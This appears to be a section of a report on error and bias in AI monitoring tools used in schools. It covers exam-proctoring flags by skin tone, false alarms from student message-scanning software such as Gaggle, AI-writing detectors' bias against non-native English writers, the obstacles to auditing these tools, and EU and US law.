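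Estimates of the category's overall rate from the noisy human labels were less than one percentage point off on average, even though the same labels made the relationship look much weaker than it was. A school that checked only whether human and model labels showed the same amount of reasoning overall could miss this distortion.

Chew and Williams propose having an expert decide the correct label for a random part of the hand-labelled sample, 10–25% of it in their simulations. A second correction, of the same form as the first, then adjusts the coders' labels towards the expert's. The expert can concentrate on items where the coders disagree but must also see some where they agree, because coders can agree on a wrong label. With this step, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, but they were much wider. On a set of real Wikipedia comments, the interval was more than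 twice as wide as it would have been with correct labels for the whole sample.

An expert who shares the coders' bias will pass it on to the corrected results, and the confidence interval will look perfectly sound.

Even with flawless human labels, the method corrects only estimates of averages and relationships. Egami and colleagues designed it for researchers who have all the texts from the start, and they note that it doesn't help when someone needs the correct label for an individual text. A researcher could use it to find that two groups of students reason equally often, but a teacher who receives an alert about one student still gets the model's original label, which is as likely to be wrong as before.

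## Field evidence from monitoring and proctoring systems in schools

A wrong label does the most damage to a student when it leads to an accusation, a search or a call to the police. Three kinds of software used in schools and universities can lead to these outcomes: programs that monitor students during online exams, programs that scan their messages for signs of danger, and detectors of AI-written work. The evidence comes from a few academic studies and from journalists, lawsuits and public records. Researchers have compared errors between groups of students for exam software and AI detectors, but there seems to be no published comparison for message scanning.

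### Flags in online exams

Proctoring means supervising an exam to prevent cheating. In a decision on complaints about online recruitment tests, the European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), distinguishes live remote proctoring, in which a person watches the candidate, from automated proctoring, in which only software does. Respondus Monitor, which at least 1,500 American universities use, is automated. It films students through their webcams and raises a flag when, for instance, it can't find a face, finds a second one or loses the connection. It also rates each recording as low, medium or high priority for review and lists the high-priority ones first for the instructor.

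*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* examined a proctoring program's output for 357 students in four large science and technology courses at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020. A researcher sorted the students into six categories of skin tone from photographs the students took at the start of the exam. A second rater chose the same category for only 47% of a sample but was almost always within one category, so the researchers merged the six categories into three.

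| Average per student | Darker skin (41) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam in which software found a face | 78% | 87% | 92% |
| Share of exam under a flag | 7.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

"Missing from frame" flags account for about four-fifths of the gap in flags between students with darker and lighter skin. Darker-skinned students were also significantly more likely to receive a medium or high priority.

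To see whether the flags were right, the researchers watched the 298 recordings that were still available. They saw possible cheating in 12, none of which showed a Black student. Students in all three groups covered their faces or moved out of the frame about equally often. Because there were so few possible cases of cheating, almost every student the software flagged was a false positive, so a gap in flagging rates is close to a gap in false-positive rates. This check was limited because a camera can't show everything a student does, and the people who judged the recordings could see each student's skin colour.

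Lighting may explain some of the gap. Students with darker and medium skin were more often lit from behind or from the side (p = 0.03). The researchers doubt that this matters much because the result was only weakly significant, but a p-value measures the evidence for a difference, not the size of its effect. In Sadashiva and colleagues' study of emotion recognition, lighting affected the models slightly more than skin tone did. Software that fails in some students' rooms still puts them at a disadvantage, though better lighting might help them sooner than new training data would.

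The results by sex are less clear. Men and women differed on almost none of the measures, except that the software found men's faces slightly less often. The 24 women with darker skin received 5.6 times as many flags as women with lighter skin, and the researchers conclude that they face much more bias than men with darker skin. But there were only 17 men with darker skin, and the software found their faces 81% of the time, compared with 78% for the 24 women. These women also had significantly more flags for internet interruptions.

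In 2021 a researcher, Satheesan, tested the face detector used by another program, Proctorio. It found no face in more than half of the photographs of Black people and in 33% of those of Latinx people. The 33% figure appears in downes.ca's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces*. In *Watching the watchers*, Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered the software that American law schools use for remote exams. They also tested the most widely used program's face model for bias by skin tone and race. Cohney (2022), one of the team, reports that the model did significantly worse than the best off-the-shelf models. All these tests date from 2020 to 2022, and vendors may have replaced their models since then.

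A falsely flagged student has some protection, because an instructor who takes the time to watch the recording can see that she never left her seat. Indiana University's *Proctoring and Equity* also points out that a biased system draws an instructor's attention to some students more than others, even if the instructor makes every decision. If two students glance at their notes and the software marks only one for review, only that one is likely to face an accusation.

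According to datenschutz notizen's *Online proctoring and data protection in Germany and France*, Bavaria's rules generally prohibit automated facial recognition and behavioural analysis in exams. Where a university uses automated video supervision, it must tell students, before they consent, that they can take the exam in person.

### Software that scans students' messages

Programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm, violence or abuse. Gaggle can read emails, documents, links and calendar entries. The company says that trained safety professionals remove false positives before it alerts a school. However, students suing over the software in Lawrence, Kansas, allege that it outsources this work to contractors, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

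The best figures on false alarms come from the same district, Lawrence. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, found that Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 false alarms about homework. Precision was therefore little more than a third, even after Gaggle's own reviewers had filtered the alerts.

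Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends mainly on what happens after an alert. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and two false alarms for each real problem may be justified if an alert leads to a talk with a counsellor. In *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by the Associated Press and the *Seattle Times*, a counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, welcomes even less serious alerts as a chance to meet students she doesn't know.

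Elsewhere, the response to alerts has been much harsher. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for psychiatric assessment. In Tennessee in 2023, classmates teased a 13-year-old girl about her tan and called her Mexican, and she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

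A human coder who saw only that sentence might well have labelled it a threat too. The mistake came from judging one message without the conversation around it. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school should have treated it as a teachable moment, and that the software exists to catch problems before the police need to get involved. But a Tennessee law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left the school little room to respond as he suggested.

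The published figures don't compare alerts by race, home language or disability. The closest comparison available is between schools. In the Vancouver district, Gaggle alerts concerned nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of enrolment, but about a quarter of the students at its arts school. One student there had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Arts students may write more fiction, which the software then treats as a sign of danger, or they may be at higher risk. The number of alerts isn't enough to tell which.

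A student who wants to contest a flag may no longer have the evidence. In Lawrence, Gaggle flagged photography students' work as nudity and automatically deleted the pictures from their accounts. Only the students who had copies on their own devices could show that the alarm was false. The district later changed the settings to reduce such errors.

Nine current and former students sued the district in August 2025, alleging that it searches everyone's work without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*). Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, reports that the district quietly replaced Gaggle with a similar service, ManagedMethods, during the case. The false-alarm figures for Gaggle therefore no longer describe the software in use. Student journalists waited months for the documents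 they requested. A federal judge found that the district had not acted in good faith and ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of their legal fees. The jury trial is due in January 2027.

Similar disputes have begun over software that looks for weapons in camera images. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for gun* (Griffith, 2026) describes a lawsuit from November 2026, brought after police drew their guns on four teenagers because the software had mistaken a bag of crisps for a gun. The students argue that the school system had no protocols to protect them from false alerts.

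### Detectors of AI-written work

AI-writing detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a text. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven of them on 91 essays that non-native speakers wrote for TOEFL, an English proficiency test, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed about 61% of the TOEFL essays to AI, but they almost always classified the eighth-graders' essays correctly.

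Many of these detectors relied on perplexity and treated predictable text as a sign of AI. Language models tend to choose predictable words, but so do people writing in a language they are still learning. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false-positive rate fell to about 12%.

Later tests were more favourable. In 2023 Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, reported no significant bias against English learners on texts of at least 300 words. In 2024 researchers at ETS, the organisation behind the chat-coding study, built detectors from a large sample of essays for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. But ETS trained them on essays from the same test, while teachers use general products on any kind of assignment. Both the detectors and the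 models that students use have since changed, so schools can't rely on any of these results, good or bad.

A small difference in false-positive rates can still matter in a large school system. Suppose students submit 9,000 honest essays, a fifth of them by English learners. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of the native speakers' essays and 3% of the English learners', it will flag 72 essays by native speakers and 54 by English learners. English learners would then receive 43% of the false positives, though they wrote 20% of the essays.

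AI-writing detectors are easier to audit than most software in schools because nobody has to judge what the right label is. Students can't have used ChatGPT for essays they wrote before it existed, so a school with an archive of those essays can measure false positives for each group. But students find these flags unusually hard to contest, because a detector's score, unlike a proctoring flag, doesn't point to a moment in a recording that an instructor can check. The student has to produce other evidence, such as earlier drafts or an account of how they wrote the essay.

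### Why outsiders rarely audit these systems

Lurye found that companies do not disclose their false-alert rates, so the public can learn them only if schools track them. The Associated Press analysed the Lawrence alerts after obtaining them through a public records request. Burgess and colleagues had to reverse-engineer the exam software, and the Louisville researchers worked from reports that the program sends to instructors. The Louisville researchers could not include 59 of their 357 students when they reviewed recordings, because Respondus Monitor deletes students' data when they leave the university. EFF, a digital-rights group, criticises Gaggle for claiming, based on its own measures, to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023 while keeping secret how its software works.

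Baker and colleagues explain in their OECD review why a company might prefer not to look for bias. If it publishes a flaw, competitors can use it in their marketing, journalists may criticise the company, and a regulator or plaintiff may take action, while a rival that never checked has nothing to disclose. Baker and colleagues recommend that governments require developers to check for bias and publish the results once a product has perhaps 1,000 active users. They also recommend some protection from liability for companies that follow the required security practices.

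Access to the vendor's data wouldn't be enough to measure true-positive rates, because a record of flags contains no missed cases. In Louisville, the software gave a low priority to 8 of the 12 students who may have cheated, so an instructor who reviewed only higher-priority students would have missed them. Missed cases are even harder to find among messages. If a program misses five dangerous messages in every 100,000 that it clears, an auditor would have to read about 20,000 cleared messages to find one, and almost all would be the private writing of students who had given no cause for concern. Auditors therefore can't measure this software's true-positive rates by group unless they write test messages themselves.

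Precision is easier to measure, and a school district often has the data to do it. It knows which alerts its staff dismissed, and it usually records students' race and whether they are learning English. If 10% of 1,200 alerts concerned one group, and about a third of all alerts were real, the district would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in precision of about 13 percentage points between that group and other students, assuming the alerts were independent.

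However, the result would depend on staff judgement. Suppose each of two groups has 300 alerts, of which 100 are real. Staff recognise all the real cases but also treat 40 harmless messages from the second group as threats. Precision will appear to be 33% for the first group and 47% for the second, so the software will look more accurate for the students whom staff treat more harshly. To check for this, the district could have people who don't know the students review a sample of the alerts again, with names removed.

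### The dispute over demographic data

All of these comparisons require knowing which group each student belongs to. The Louisville researchers could compare men and women because the university held the data, but it didn't record gender identity, so they couldn't check for bias against transgender students. Baker and colleagues warn that new privacy laws in many countries could make such audits impossible by preventing developers from collecting demographic data or making them delete it too soon. Privacy officers and ethics boards often make audits harder too, by treating this data as high-risk.

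A leak of students' religion, disability or sexual orientation can't be undone, and a school that collected the data for an audit may later use it for something else. Audit results for a very small group can also reveal facts about the people in it.

Another fear is that developers will use demographic data as an input to the model. *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, by Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, examines this practice in software that predicts dropout. Including the data doesn't reliably improve accuracy, and in one study it made predictions of course grades substantially worse. A school also can't change a student's race, so a prediction based on it gives staff little to act on. Supporters of including the data argue that ignoring group membership amounts to "colour-blind" racism, but the paper concludes that developers should generally use demographic data to check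 models for fairness and not as an input.

This argument is even stronger for labels of behaviour. If a proctoring program used race as an input, two students who looked away from the screen for the same length of time could receive different scores. Most of the case against using demographic data in a model therefore does not apply to giving that data to an auditor. To keep the vendor from learning any student's race, a district could hold the data itself, receive the vendor's labels under code numbers, and publish only the error rates for groups above a minimum size.

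### The European Union's AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A system that labels students as bored from camera footage is therefore illegal, but one that infers boredom from hint requests and pauses probably isn't, even though the teacher receives the same label.

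The AI Act allows exam monitoring but classes it as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses in education, reproduced by Limante (2026) in *AI in Education*, includes "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests". According to the recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, such systems are high-risk because they may determine the course of a person's education and career. Automated proctoring clearly fits this description. An AI-writing detector fits if students write the essay in an exam, but it is less clear whether homework counts as a test. The list doesn't mention scanning messages for danger. It does include software that evaluates what students have learned, so some systems that label students' reasoning may qualify.

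Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, but in July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed the rules for these uses to 2 December 2027. It did so partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published one standard by that month. A system already in use on the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A proctoring program that a private university buys in 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years.

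The amendment also changed who may use sensitive data to look for bias. A new article lets developers of high-risk systems do so where strictly necessary, and extends the permission to other developers and to organisations that use AI systems, such as schools, if the bias could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It creates no duty for this second group to look for bias. Anyone who relies on the permission must meet these conditions, among others:

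- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient.
- Strong security measures protect the data, and only authorised people have access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.

The conditions on access and deletion make a good audit harder. A developer can't hand the data to an outside auditor, so the auditor may have to send the developer an analysis to run and accept the results. And if a school deletes the data after correcting a bias, it can't repeat the audit on the same students when the vendor updates the model.

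These conditions apply only to special categories of data under European law, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age, home language and family income are not special categories, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them. A European school could therefore check, without using the new permission, whether an AI-writing detector wrongly flags non-native speakers more often than native speakers.

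### Civil-rights and state law in the United States

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly all public schools and most universities. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals can't sue under Title VI over disparate impact, meaning a practice that harms one group more than others without any intent to discriminate. A student who can show only that a proctoring program fails to detect darker faces more often therefore depends on the government to act.

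The federal government has become much less likely to challenge software for its disparate impact on students. In April 2025 an executive order by President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, but intent is hard to prove when the disparity comes from a gap in a vendor's training data. Students with disabilities have a more practical option, since federal law entitles them to reasonable adjustments. A student whose condition makes her look away from the screen or talk to herself can ask for another form of supervision before the software flags her.

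State laws mostly regulate data collection, not the accuracy of labels. Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face, and people can sue companies that don't. A vendor that gets consent complies even if its software often overlooks students. Judges have dismissed some claims against universities over exam software, because the Illinois law exempts financial institutions and universities handle student loans. New York's education commissioner went further in 2023 and banned facial recognition in schools. In Lawrence, the students' one victory so far came under the Kansas Open Records Act, which covers the district's contracts and internal messages but gives students no right to have a flag corrected.
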